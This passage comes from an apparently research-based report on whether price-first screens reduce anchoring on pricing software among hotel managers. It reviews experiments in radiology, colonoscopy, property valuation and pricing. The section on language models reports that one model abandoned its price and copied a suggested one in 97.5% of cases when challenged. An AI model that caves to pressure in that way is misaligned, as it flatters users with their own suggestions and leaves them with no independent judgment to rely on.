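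The response of 0.57 to the recommended price may reflect attempts to cooperate rather than anchoring. The recommendation contained no information about demand, but the sellers knew that the algorithm aimed to raise everyone's profits and that their competitors saw the same number. They could therefore use it to predict what competitors were likely to charge. If a seller expects competitors to charge 10, charging 10 too is a reasonable attempt to cooperate.

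In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) made the recommended price very easy to accept. Pairs of sellers competed for 60 simulated customers who would pay up to 4. Of the 300 participants, a third set prices alone, a third could hand pricing over completely to an algorithm, and a third could adopt an algorithm that filled in a price they could overwrite. The algorithm recommended 4 as long as both sellers charged 4, and responded to undercutting with a price of 1.

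When both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A seller who charged 3 instead would take every customer and earn 180, but then only 30 in the next round, when both charged 1. That makes 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4, so undercutting a seller who followed the algorithm earned less. But following the algorithm was risky if the other seller might undercut first.

Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm and undercut its prices, and fewer adopted it in later games. By the fifth and last game, market prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. A filled-in price evidently doesn't always have much influence on people who have only one price to set and a clear reason to change it, but a manager with 300 rates to approve is in a different position.

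### What explains the range

The figures below all measure how far people's prices moved for each unit of change in the displayed number. They come from different methods, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Setting | Response | What a change in the number could reasonably tell people |
|---|---|---|
| E-commerce listings | 0.17 | Nothing about the item, though sellers probably could not know this |
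| Used cars in Pakistan | roughly 0.1, mostly also present among sellers who saw no number | What the car might sell for |
| Asking prices of American homes | 0.58 to 0.73 | What the home is worth, and what buyers will see |
| Sale prices of American homes, for a given asking price | 0.08 | What the home is worth beyond what the asking price implies |
| Laboratory sellers with shared recommendations | 0.22 to 0.57 | What competitors might charge |

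The two largest responses occurred where the number also affected, or seemed likely to affect, what other people would do. This may explain more of the range than any difference in how easily people anchor. The size of the change could matter too. An algorithm update usually changes a home's estimated value by a believable amount, while a seller who receives a recommended price 30% too high may notice the error and disregard the recommendation. If so, the response to ordinary errors on the e-commerce platform would be larger than 0.17.

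Experience seems to reduce the effect of displayed prices, but the laboratory results suggest that this happens mainly when people find out quickly what a bad price cost them. Homeowners sell too rarely to learn this way, and hotel managers never find out what the right price was. Hotels also differ in location and quality, so a hotel that charges slightly more than its neighbour doesn't lose every guest. The competition that gradually reduced the effect of inflated advice in the laboratory would therefore be weaker among hotels.

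None of these studies separates anchoring from sensible use of the number, because none compares people's response with the response that the number's accuracy justified. A hotel chain could separate the two by adding $20 to some recommended prices, subtracting $20 from others, and telling managers which change it had made to each price. Managers who saw $240 and managers who saw $200 would then both know that the software had recommended $220. If the first group charged $212 on average and the second $208, the anchoring index would be 4/40, or 0.1, and the $4 difference would not reflect any difference in information. However, the disclosure might make managers more cautious, so an ordinary recommended price could influence them more.

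## Whether pricing first helps people catch the software's errors

Reducing a displayed price's influence on people helps when the software is wrong and hurts when it is right. A fair comparison of designs therefore needs to measure how often people reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. A design that raises both rates by similar amounts may only have made people more likely to reject recommendations in general.

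### What a lower weight gains and loses

Suppose the right price for one room is $180 and the manager's own price is the same, but a data error leads the software to recommend $240. For another room, the software correctly recommends $220, and the manager's own price of $180 is $40 too low. The table compares a manager who gives the software's price a weight of 0.8 with one who gives it 0.5, perhaps because the second manager recorded their own price first.

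| Room | Final price at a weight of 0.8 | Final price at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrong: recommended $240, right price $180 | $228 ($48 too high) | $210 ($30 too high) |
| Software right: recommended $220, right price $220 | $212 ($8 too low) | $200 ($20 too low) |

The lower weight reduces the error by $18 on the first room and increases it by $12 on the second. If every dollar of error does the same harm and the hotel has only these two kinds of room, the lower weight is better when the software is wrong on more than 40% of rooms (12/(12 + 18)). If harm grows with the square of the error, so that one large mistake is worse than several small ones, the threshold falls to about 19%. If the software gets 10% of prices wrong, the manager who gives it more weight does better under either assumption.

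A manager who knew which number to trust would charge $180 for the first room and $220 for the second. The main disagreement is whether recording a price first helps managers tell such rooms apart. Supporters expect a manager who sees $180 next to $240 to look for the cause of the gap, while sceptics expect the manager to defend the number they typed.

Counting stopped and discarded recommendations also requires a cutoff for acceptable error, because a manager may correct only part of an error. If the hotel tolerates errors of up to $25, a manager using either weight in the table neither stops the wrong recommendation nor discards the right one. Most experiments avoid this problem by having people choose from a few fixed answers.

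### Checking advice that is already on the screen

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for used-car prices. They showed 240 adults in Germany and Austria real listings from a car website, along with an AI system's opinion on whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. The participants had experience with buying or assessing used cars, but none worked as dealers or appraisers. Three car experts decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

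People who saw only the AI's overall verdict overrode 43.8% of its wrong answers and 32.2% of its right ones. They were right 61.8% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always agreed with the AI. Across all versions of the experiment, 68% of overrides rejected right answers, compared with the 75% expected from overriding at random, so people were only slightly better than chance at finding the AI's errors.

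Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with a written reason for each. These people agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. They rejected 35.4% of its wrong answers and 22.6% of its right ones. Their accuracy rose to 66.9% because the AI was usually right, but the advice they accepted was no more likely to be right than the advice the other group accepted. In both groups, 21.7% of accepted advice was wrong, compared with 25% of all the advice they received.

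Accuracy alone can therefore make a design look like a better check when it has only made people agree with the AI more often. Everyone in this experiment saw the AI's answer alongside the listing, so the results show how weak a check can be when people see that answer before giving their own. They don't show whether committing to an answer first would have made the check stronger.

### Experiments that changed the order

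Psychologists were comparing the two orders before pricing software was common. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) had some people choose an answer before hearing from advisers, while others heard the advice first. Later researchers replaced the advisers with algorithms, and their results conflict. According to a summary by Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen (2019) found that people predicted slightly better overall when they recorded a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. A 2021 experiment by Fogliato and two other co-authors found no anchoring and no difference in performance between the orders.

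Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they decided first. Deciding first is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can accept advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) lists other methods, such as a 30-second wait or showing the advice only on request. All three experiments with algorithms used members of the public, who had no professional routine to disrupt and little expertise to draw on.

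Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The software displayed its confidence in each finding as a percentage and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the software's output from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them. Between 10 and 13 other radiologists had already labelled each image, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

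The radiologists who answered first reported 65% of the findings that the software flagged, compared with 71% in the software-first group. Part of this difference looks like anchoring in the strict sense. Confidence scores of 59% and 60% are almost the same evidence, but only the second came with a flag. At that cutoff, the estimated chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the software-first group and by 11 among those who answered first. Some of the jump may have been sensible, since a radiologist could take the flag as guidance on how to read the percentages.

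Answering first cut the flag's influence by more than half, but it did much less to help radiologists catch errors. On findings where radiologists usually agree, which is where the majority view is most reliable, those who answered first caught 66% of the software's wrong answers, while the software-first group caught 62%. They also rejected 6% of its right answers, compared with 4% in the software-first group. With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance.

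Taken at face value, these rates favour the software-first design unless missed errors are very harmful. The software was right about 94% of the time across all findings, so in every 1,000 findings, answering first would stop about 2 more of the 60 wrong answers but discard about 19 more of the 940 right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about eight times as much harm as discarding a right one.

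A hotel's figures could be quite different. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so most of the software's correct answers were that a dog did not have a particular problem. Radiologists seldom disputed those answers. Managers would probably disagree with pricing software more often.

The order also mattered less for urgent findings. When the software flagged something that needed immediate care, the software-first group reported it 67% of the time and the other group 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined urgent findings thoroughly regardless of what the software showed. If hotel managers behave similarly, they will anchor on the software's recommendations mainly when setting routine rates, and pricing first will make little difference to the New Year's Eve rate, which they already worry about.

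### What people do when the software disagrees

The radiologists who answered first formed independent judgments but made little use of the software's. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the software's. At the end, they still disagreed with the software on 11% of findings. Since the software was right on 94% of all findings and they were right on 90%, the software must have been right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

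Radiologists who answered first may also have been less willing to ask for help. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the software had not flagged, those in the software-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% of the time for those who had answered first. These estimates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If the pattern is real, recording an answer first could discourage the conversation with a colleague that would settle whether the radiologist or the software is right.

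Doctors revised more readily when an AI system explained where it disagreed with them. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after writing their own answers. Doctors who answered first then received a summary of where the AI agreed and disagreed with them, with comments on each point. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

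Doctors who had the AI from the start scored 85% overall, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the doctors who had the AI from the start scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored 87% on its own, so doctors usually gained by relying on it. Everett and colleagues did not separately score the cases where the AI was wrong, so the trial is better evidence of the benefit of good advice than of how well doctors catch the AI's errors.

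The trial changed the AI's input as well as the order. In the group that answered first, the AI received the doctors' answers along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers influenced it. These doctors may therefore have received worse advice. Pricing software that computes its number before the manager types anything would avoid this problem.

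Working out an answer first might also help over time, by keeping people in practice at judging without the software. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a test of this idea in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw an AI system's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and others practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without AI answers. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group. Its odds of a right answer were 0.79 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.62 to just over 1). However, the AI's practice answers were always right, so participants had no errors to catch. Ten claims are also little practice compared with a manager's years of setting rates.

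### How far people move after recording a number

A hotel manager can move part of the way toward the software's price, whereas a radiologist can only keep or reverse a yes-or-no answer. People who first record their own number often move a long way toward the advice they then receive. In an online game described in Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They entered a forecast, saw a recommendation and then gave a final forecast.

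Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to recommendations labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, and 0.55 each to those labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant and from a human expert. The researchers had set all the recommendations in advance. The estimated weights are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.79 for the first, but they don't suggest that people ignore advice after committing to a number.

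A different calculation from the same rounds gives much lower weights. When Liu and Sinchaisri averaged the weights for each person and then across people, the figures for the two AI sources were 0.38 and 0.41. The higher figures come from fitting one weight to everyone's forecasts at once, which gives large gaps between forecast and advice more influence. Suppose a hotel manager gives the software a weight of 0.2 when it is $10 away and 0.7 when it is $40 away. The simple average is 0.45, but the fitted weight is:

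(0.2 × 10² + 0.7 × 40²) / (10² + 40²) = 1,140/1,700 ≈ 0.67

The difference between the two sets of figures therefore suggests that people moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own forecast. This helps when a large gap comes from the person's own mistake, but hurts when the software is wrong. A manager who chose $180 and then sees the software recommend $240 may take the gap as evidence against the $180.

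In the rounds these weights come from, advice reduced the average error from 69.4 to 45.6 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so moving toward it was usually right. Because all participants forecast before seeing the advice, the experiment cannot show whether they would have moved further toward it if they had seen it earlier.

The same limitation applies to a larger experiment on house prices. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), 421 Americans estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised each estimate with a model's prediction and their own earlier guess on the screen. Revising reduced their average error by about 6 percentage points. The procedure is close to a price-first design for hotels, and the result suggests that people can use good advice after committing to a price.

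However, people did not make full use of the model's information. The researchers tested two equally accurate models, one of which used two features of the house that people saw only under meaningless labels and could not easily use themselves. That model should have helped people more, but it reduced their error by 6.2 points, only slightly more than the other model's 6.0. When the screen highlighted the features for which the model added most to people's own judgment, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. A price-first screen may therefore work better if it displays the two numbers and also explains what information the software has that the manager doesn't.

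In the tumour-cell study, Rosbach and colleagues found that the software pulled experts' estimates toward its number whether that made the estimates better or worse. However, the experts' first estimates were not on the screen, and seeing them might have made the experts more selective about when to follow the software.

The calorie experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, the main evidence for stubbornness, suggest that having an opinion makes people stubborn, whether or not they record it. If so, because managers who know the hotel well already have a price in mind, a price-first screen would make them little more stubborn, but it would also protect them less from anchoring on the software's price.

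### Looking at the facts before the number

A hotel could display the bookings and competitors' rates before the software's recommendation, without asking anyone to record a price. The product-rating experiment in *First Impressions* gives some support for this. Its 278 participants rated each product from the seller's description, then saw an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. The summary moved their ratings toward its assessment by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points when it came after them.

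People who have already read four reviews have less to learn from a summary, so it makes some sense that the summary affected them less. But that does not explain why the reviews lost no influence when people read them second. The researchers had also edited the summaries to be wholly positive or wholly negative, and no product had a right rating. The experiment therefore shows that reading facts first can weaken the influence of a later AI opinion, but it does not show whether doing so improves the final judgment.

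Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested the order more directly, but their statistics are hard to trust. They asked 289 people to estimate eight quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi. Participants saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after some background information. The researchers report that estimates stayed closer to the number when it came first, with an effect of 0.52 standard deviations. But the paper's group averages and spreads imply an effect of about 0.79, and its test statistic implies about 0.76.

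The discrepancy matters because Wu and colleagues had predicted an effect between 0.35 and 0.55. The reported figure is within that range and confirms their theory, but both recalculated figures fall outside it. The direction of the result may still be right. However, participants did not record an estimate before seeing the number, so even a sound version of this experiment would not test whether pricing first helps.

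### The nearest tests in property valuation

Eriksen and colleagues have studied houses appraised twice within a short time, once by an appraiser who knew the price in the sale contract and once by another who did not. Comparing the two appraisals can show how much knowing a price changes a professional's valuation. However, these studies don't test what happens when the same appraiser records a value and then learns the price, as in a price-first design.

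Another approach is for the software to show valuers the number but warn them about it. Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How (2019), in *Reducing the property appraisal bias with decision support systems*, had people in South Africa appraise a fictitious property with either standard valuation software or a version designed to counter anchoring. They found that the modified version could reduce anchoring and bring valuations closer together, though the results were "not as robust as expected".

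This result is more encouraging than the earlier experiments in which explicit warnings failed, perhaps because software can warn valuers during the valuation, when they can act on it. But a warning against the asking price is easier to justify than one against a recommended price. If pricing software tells managers to distrust its recommendations, they will also distrust the correct ones. Evans and colleagues measured bias and variation between valuations, but not how often people discarded a good number.

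Le and colleagues measured something close to both rates in an experiment where some participants never saw the recommendation. They asked 302 people to place 12 houses in a low, medium or high price band, using six facts about each house and help from a model. The model was wrong about half of the houses, and the participants did not know this. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against every band, also without the prediction.

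| What people saw | Wrong predictions not followed | Right predictions not followed |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 26% | 18% |
| The evidence for the prediction only | 46% | 41% |
| The evidence for and against every band | 47% | 24% |

Withholding the model's prediction made people disagree with it more often, but the second group was almost as likely to disagree when the model was right as when it was wrong. People in that group struggled to interpret evidence without knowing which band it supported, so many relied on their own impression of the house. The third group disagreed with nearly the same share of wrong predictions but far fewer right ones. The improvement in judgment therefore came mostly from being able to compare the alternatives.

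With three bands, a person can reject a wrong prediction and still choose a wrong band, so the first column overstates how many errors people corrected. The result would also be less favourable with better software. If the software were wrong on 100 of 1,000 houses instead of half, then at the same rates the third group would avoid about 21 more wrong predictions than the first but reject about 60 more right ones. The change would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong prediction did roughly three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

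A hotel could try a similar screen that sets out the case for $180, $200 and $220 without marking the software's choice, then reveals that choice after the manager has entered a price. How well this worked would depend on the quality of the evidence. For one house that belonged in the high band, all the model's evidence favoured the medium band and counted strongly against the high one, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

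## Whether a person's first price stays independent of the software

If the manager enters a price of $180 before seeing the software's recommendation of $220, today's recommendation can't influence the $180, but the software still can in other ways. The manager may remember last week's recommended prices, or put little effort into the first price because the software is about to correct it. After years of assistance, the manager may also have become worse at pricing alone. A manager can also influence the recommendation by changing the software's inputs until it produces the price the manager wanted.

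### Last week's recommended price

In the nine European hotels, managers would still see the current rate on the screen if the recommendation were hidden. That rate is often an old recommendation, since managers usually copied the software's price when they changed a rate.

Suppose the right price for a room is $180 and the software recommends $220 every week. In the first week, the manager enters $180, sees the $220 and moves three quarters of the way toward it, so the hotel charges $210. A week later, the manager checks the bookings again, arrives at $180, and averages that with the current rate of $210 to get an own price of $195. Moving three quarters of the way to $220 again brings the hotel's price to about $214. After that, both prices barely change, and the manager's own price settles near $197.

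The weight on advice is 0.75 every week. But the hotel's price has gone from $180 to $214, about 86% of the way to $220, because the software now also influences the manager's own price. The gap between the manager's own price and the recommended one has shrunk from $40 to $23, although nobody has learned anything new about the room. A hotel that called in a second manager for gaps above $30 would do so in the first week but not in the second.

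Property appraisers seem to hold on to their earlier figures. In *A Longitudinal Examination of the Appraisal Smoothing Hypothesis*, Diaz and Wolverton (1998) asked expert appraisers from Atlanta to value a hypothetical apartment project in Phoenix. Eight months later, the same appraisers updated their valuations for changes in the market and the property, while a separate group of Atlanta experts valued the project for the first time. The returning appraisers adjusted too little compared with the first-time group. Some of their caution may have been sensible, because an earlier valuation contains information about a property, but both groups had the same new conditions to consider.

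These appraisers were holding on to their own number rather than one from software, and they were far from their home market. Experiments by Diaz and by Diaz and Hansz found a contrast between familiar and unfamiliar areas, so managers who know their hotel well may carry over less from old rates. But managers often return to a price after a few days, when they are more likely to remember it than after eight months.

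People can also pick up a pattern of errors without remembering any particular number. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people judge whether simulated tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones, supposedly to diagnose a disease. Some participants saw advice from a fictitious AI system, which was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In one experiment, people with the advice misclassified 35% of these samples, while people working alone misclassified 6%. After the researchers removed the advice, people who had seen it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for those who had always worked alone. In another experiment, the error rate was 37% with the advice and 33% after the researchers removed it.

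That last experiment also tested whether working alone first would protect people. Half the participants began without advice and misclassified 7% of the samples in question. When the advice appeared, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as for people who had received it from the start. About 81% of all participants noticed that the system made mistakes. A hotel could not count on a few weeks of training without the software to protect new managers' judgment later.

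The participants were not professionals, and the researchers tested them within a single session, so the inherited errors might have faded by the next day. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports a similar effect in several other kinds of task. People who repeatedly used a biased AI system became more biased themselves. If pricing software always set Sunday rates too high, managers who had used it for years might do the same on their own. The two prices would then agree on Sundays because they shared an error, so the manager's price would add less information.

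Warnings seem to reduce this problem without removing it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute told some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the advice stopped, warned participants misclassified about 14% of the samples on which it had been wrong, compared with about 28% for unwarned participants. In another experiment, participants who received both the warning and the advice still made more errors than those who never received the advice.

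### Effort when advice is on its way

A manager who knows that the software's price is about to appear has less reason to work hard on their own. In an invented example, a manager who sets prices without software spends four minutes on each room and is typically off by $20. Doubling the time would halve the variance of the error. In a price-first design, the same manager gives the software's price a weight of 0.75 in the final price, so only a quarter of any error in the manager's first price carries through.

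If harm grows with the square of the error, the manager's total cost per room is:

cost = (1 − w)² × V / t + c × t

Here *w* is the weight on the software, *t* is the time in minutes, *V* is the variance of the manager's error after one minute, and *c* is the cost of a minute. The software's own error adds a fixed amount that the manager's time can't change. The cost is lowest when:

t = (1 − w) × √(V / c)

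The best time to spend on each room is proportional to 1 − w, so giving the software a weight of 0.75 cuts it from four minutes to one. The typical error of the manager's own price then doubles to $40. With that error, the manager should give software with an independent typical error of $10 a weight of 0.94, and at that weight should spend only about 14 seconds on each room. Even careful, unbiased managers could end up entering prices that are almost useless as a check.

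A hotel could weaken this incentive by publishing some of the manager's own prices unrevised. If it did so for one room in ten, chosen at random after the manager had entered a price, the best time to spend at a weight of 0.75 would rise from 60 seconds to about 95. The hotel would have to accept some worse prices.

There is some evidence that people look less carefully when they have advice. In the tissue experiments, errors on the samples with wrong advice increased as the assisted phase went on, and Vicente and Matute suggest that participants were checking the samples less. They also mention fatigue, although people working alone had a steady error rate of about 5% or 6%. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when detection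 software was on. In both cases, the advice was already on the screen. A manager who is only expecting advice must still produce a number, so the loss of effort could be smaller.

### Skill after months of assistance

Even a manager who works hard on the first price may have become worse at setting one. The most direct evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced the software, the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

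The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more often men, which would raise it. After adjusting for both, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that a seasonal pattern or a longer trend could explain the fall, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software.

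Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline in Norway. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used detection software and in 27.2% after the researchers removed it (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, although the two studies measured different outcomes. Seven less experienced doctors also showed no significant change in their unassisted work. The experienced doctors had found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

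The timing also differed. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. A manager in a price-first design is more like the Polish doctors, because the manager sees the software's price after entering each price. If the Polish decline was real, regular unassisted work did not prevent it. But pricing a room is very different from spotting a growth on a moving image, and a manager who must price every room gets more practice than one who only approves recommendations.

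### When the manager changes the software's answer

For *Application of Heuristics to Revenue Management Systems Override Decision-Making*, Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025) interviewed 20 revenue professionals about how they override the software. Eleven often steered it toward a reference point, such as last year's rates or a performance target, usually by changing the data and restrictions it uses to compute a price. Some described using trial and error. The researchers call this steering "anchoring", although it is deliberate.

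Company rules can encourage the practice. One interviewee described a performance target that limited the number of overrides, and another said staff were "encouraged to override only the inputs". Many also believed the software would learn from changed inputs but not from a price typed over its recommendation. The other nine interviewees relied more on their own market knowledge and tended to change the recommended price directly.

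Mohammed and Denizci Guillet then surveyed 172 revenue professionals in 30 countries, recruited through LinkedIn, conferences and trade associations. Those who agreed more strongly with statements about relying on a reference point rated their hotels' performance higher but their overrides as less effective. Respondents supplied all the data themselves, including the room rates and occupancy figures used to check the performance ratings. The survey also measured agreement with general statements rather than how often anyone changed an input. The interviews give good reason to think that the practice exists, but neither they nor the survey can establish how many recommended prices it affects.

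When managers do this, agreement between the two prices proves little. For example, a manager might want to charge $180 when the software recommends $220, then lower the demand forecast until the recommendation falls to $185. The two logged prices are now only $5 apart, but both reflect the manager's opinion.

Suppose that when the manager leaves the inputs alone, the software agrees with the manager on 80% of the rooms the manager has priced correctly and 20% of those the manager has priced wrongly. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the manager is right by 80/20, or 4. If the manager changes the inputs to remove half of the disagreements in each group, the rates of agreement rise to 90% and 60%, and agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the manager removed every disagreement, agreement would carry no information.

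### A language model in place of the manager

A hotel could ask a language model for the second price instead, but suggested prices also influence models. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), collected more than 350,000 recommended prices for a T-shirt from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When a suggestion of $78 came before Claude's answer, it raised Claude's average price by about $6, from $64. When the researchers mentioned $78 after Claude had given a price and asked whether it was sure, it switched to exactly $78 in 97.5% of cases. Giving a price first did not protect Claude from the suggestion, though asking "Are you sure?" puts more pressure on a model than displaying a number. GPT-5.4 Mini copied a high suggestion exactly in 7% of cases when the suggestion came first and 32% after a challenge, but 85% of its prices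 were already within $2 of the suggestion when it came first. Larger models may behave differently. A hotel that wants a second price from any model should request it in a fresh conversation that contains neither the recommended price nor the current rate.

### Testing whether an own price is a second measurement

A firm can test for each of these problems if it records the manager's own price, the time spent setting it, the rates on the screen, the recommended price and every change to the inputs.

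| Condition | Where to look in the records | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Old recommendations don't carry over into the own price | Rooms for which the software made an error that the vendor has since fixed | Own prices still lean in the direction of the old error, compared with those for similar rooms |
| The manager works on the price | Days when the software was down and the manager's price went live unrevised | On ordinary days, managers spend much less time and respond less to changes in bookings |
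| The manager can still price without help | Managers' unaided occupancy forecasts, compared with the number of guests who came | Forecast errors grow over time, while those of the software don't |
| The recommended price doesn't depend on the manager's opinion | Changes to inputs before the software computed its price | Many agreements disappear when the firm reruns the software with the original inputs |
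| The manager and the software make different errors | Both sets of occupancy forecasts for the same nights | The errors are strongly correlated |

Managers who work more slowly during an outage are not necessarily trying harder, since losing access to the bookings could also slow them down. A manager who changed an input to add a wedding party was giving the software information it lacked, so the firm should read the reasons for changes before treating them as attempts to steer the recommendation. If the firm also saved the software's first recommendation before anyone could edit the inputs, it would have an independent price for comparison.

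Occupancy forecasts are an imperfect substitute for prices, but the firm can check them. The firm needs the correlation between the manager's errors and the software's. Their prices would be correlated even if their errors were not, because two good judges will both charge more on busy nights. In the weight formula, the manager's estimate adds nothing to the software's when the correlation between their errors equals the software's typical error divided by the manager's. Even then, the manager's price could expose a gross fault, such as a room on sale for a penny.

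## What pricing first costs in time and consistency

Setting a price before seeing the software's recommendation takes time, and managers who stay closer to their own prices may charge different amounts for similar rooms. These drawbacks can outweigh the benefits even when the manager's first price is independent of the software. How much they matter depends on how many rooms the hotel asks managers to price this way.

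### Staff time

Answering first did not slow the veterinary radiologists. Fogliato and colleagues measured a median of 152 seconds per X-ray when the software's findings appeared at once, and 139 seconds when the radiologists recorded their own diagnoses first. The difference is too noisy to interpret, because the groups were small and the standard errors were 20 and 38 seconds. The averages were almost identical, at 189 and 191 seconds.

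The radiologists who answered first still felt that the software slowed them down. They rated its help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, while the software-first group rated it at 4.2. The answer-first group may have kept pace by ignoring most of the software's advice, since they often spent little time on its findings once these appeared.

Other medical studies suggest that answering first takes longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled reading times for lung scans. Radiologists who read a scan alone and then again with software took 78 seconds longer than radiologists without software, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 58 seconds faster to 213 seconds slower. When the software's marks appeared from the start, radiologists were 11 seconds faster, with an interval extending about eight minutes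 in either direction. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, another review of lung scans, also found that reading times rose when the software came second and fell when it came first. In the two studies that compared the orders, radiologists found about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when the software came second.

The largest difference comes from sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Sessions took almost twice as long when they used AI to check completed work as when they had its help from the start.

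These times are hard to apply to pricing. A radiologist has to examine the image whether the software's reading comes before or after, so the software can save only part of the work. A hotel manager can accept a whole week of recommended prices with a click, without looking at the bookings, so pricing first adds the work of estimating those prices.

Suppose a hotel reprices 300 rooms a day and the manager needs 30 seconds to price each one. Pricing them all would take 2.5 hours, while accepting the software's prices in batches might take ten minutes. A manager with only half an hour could price 60 rooms a day, so each room would be repriced only once every five days. Leaving old prices in place was the costliest mistake in the nine European hotels, so the delay could lose more money than the check saves.

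As a rough calculation, suppose 30 of the 300 recommended prices are wrong. No one has measured how many more of them pricing first would stop, so this example uses the results of the X-ray study, where answering first raised rejections by 4 percentage points for wrong answers and 2 for right ones. The manager would then stop 1.2 more wrong prices a day and discard 5.4 more right ones. If the manager's time costs $30 an hour, the extra 2 hours and 20 minutes cost $70. To break even, each additional wrong price stopped must save at least $58, or $81 if each discarded right price loses $5. A wrong rate for 20 rooms on a busy Saturday could easily cost that much, but a wrong rate for one room two months away probably wouldn't, because someone has time to correct it.

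Separate pricing takes even more time because someone has to settle the disagreements. Berger and colleagues found tiebreaking rates of 22% to 49%. At those rates, a second manager at the hotel would have to set another 66 to 147 prices a day, which would take roughly 33 to 74 minutes.

### Consistency between managers

Showing people a number tends to bring their decisions closer together. The best field evidence is about pay. *What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) studied an online tool from the largest American payroll company that shows employers the median salary for a job title. The study compared 586 firms that gained access to the tool with 1,419 similar firms that did not.

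For the jobs that firms looked up, the average gap between a new employee's salary and the benchmark fell by 25%, from 19.8 to 14.9 percentage points. The gap stayed the same for jobs that those firms did not look up. Salaries moved toward the benchmark from both above and below, so average pay hardly changed.

Much of this seems to be sensible learning. Cullen and colleagues argue that firms had paid different salaries partly because they did not know what others paid. The effect was larger where a market rate is a better guide. For low-skill jobs such as bank teller, where employers may see candidates as interchangeable, the gap fell from 14.5 to 8.7 points. For high-skill jobs such as software developer, it fell only from 21.9 to 18.9. Pay for low-skill jobs rose by 5% to 7%, and there was some evidence that those employees stayed longer.

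The firms did not have to record a salary before seeing the benchmark, so the study cannot show how much of this consistency a price-first design would lose. Consistency might be useful to a hotel chain with near-identical rooms, but a chain of very different hotels has less reason to want their prices to converge.

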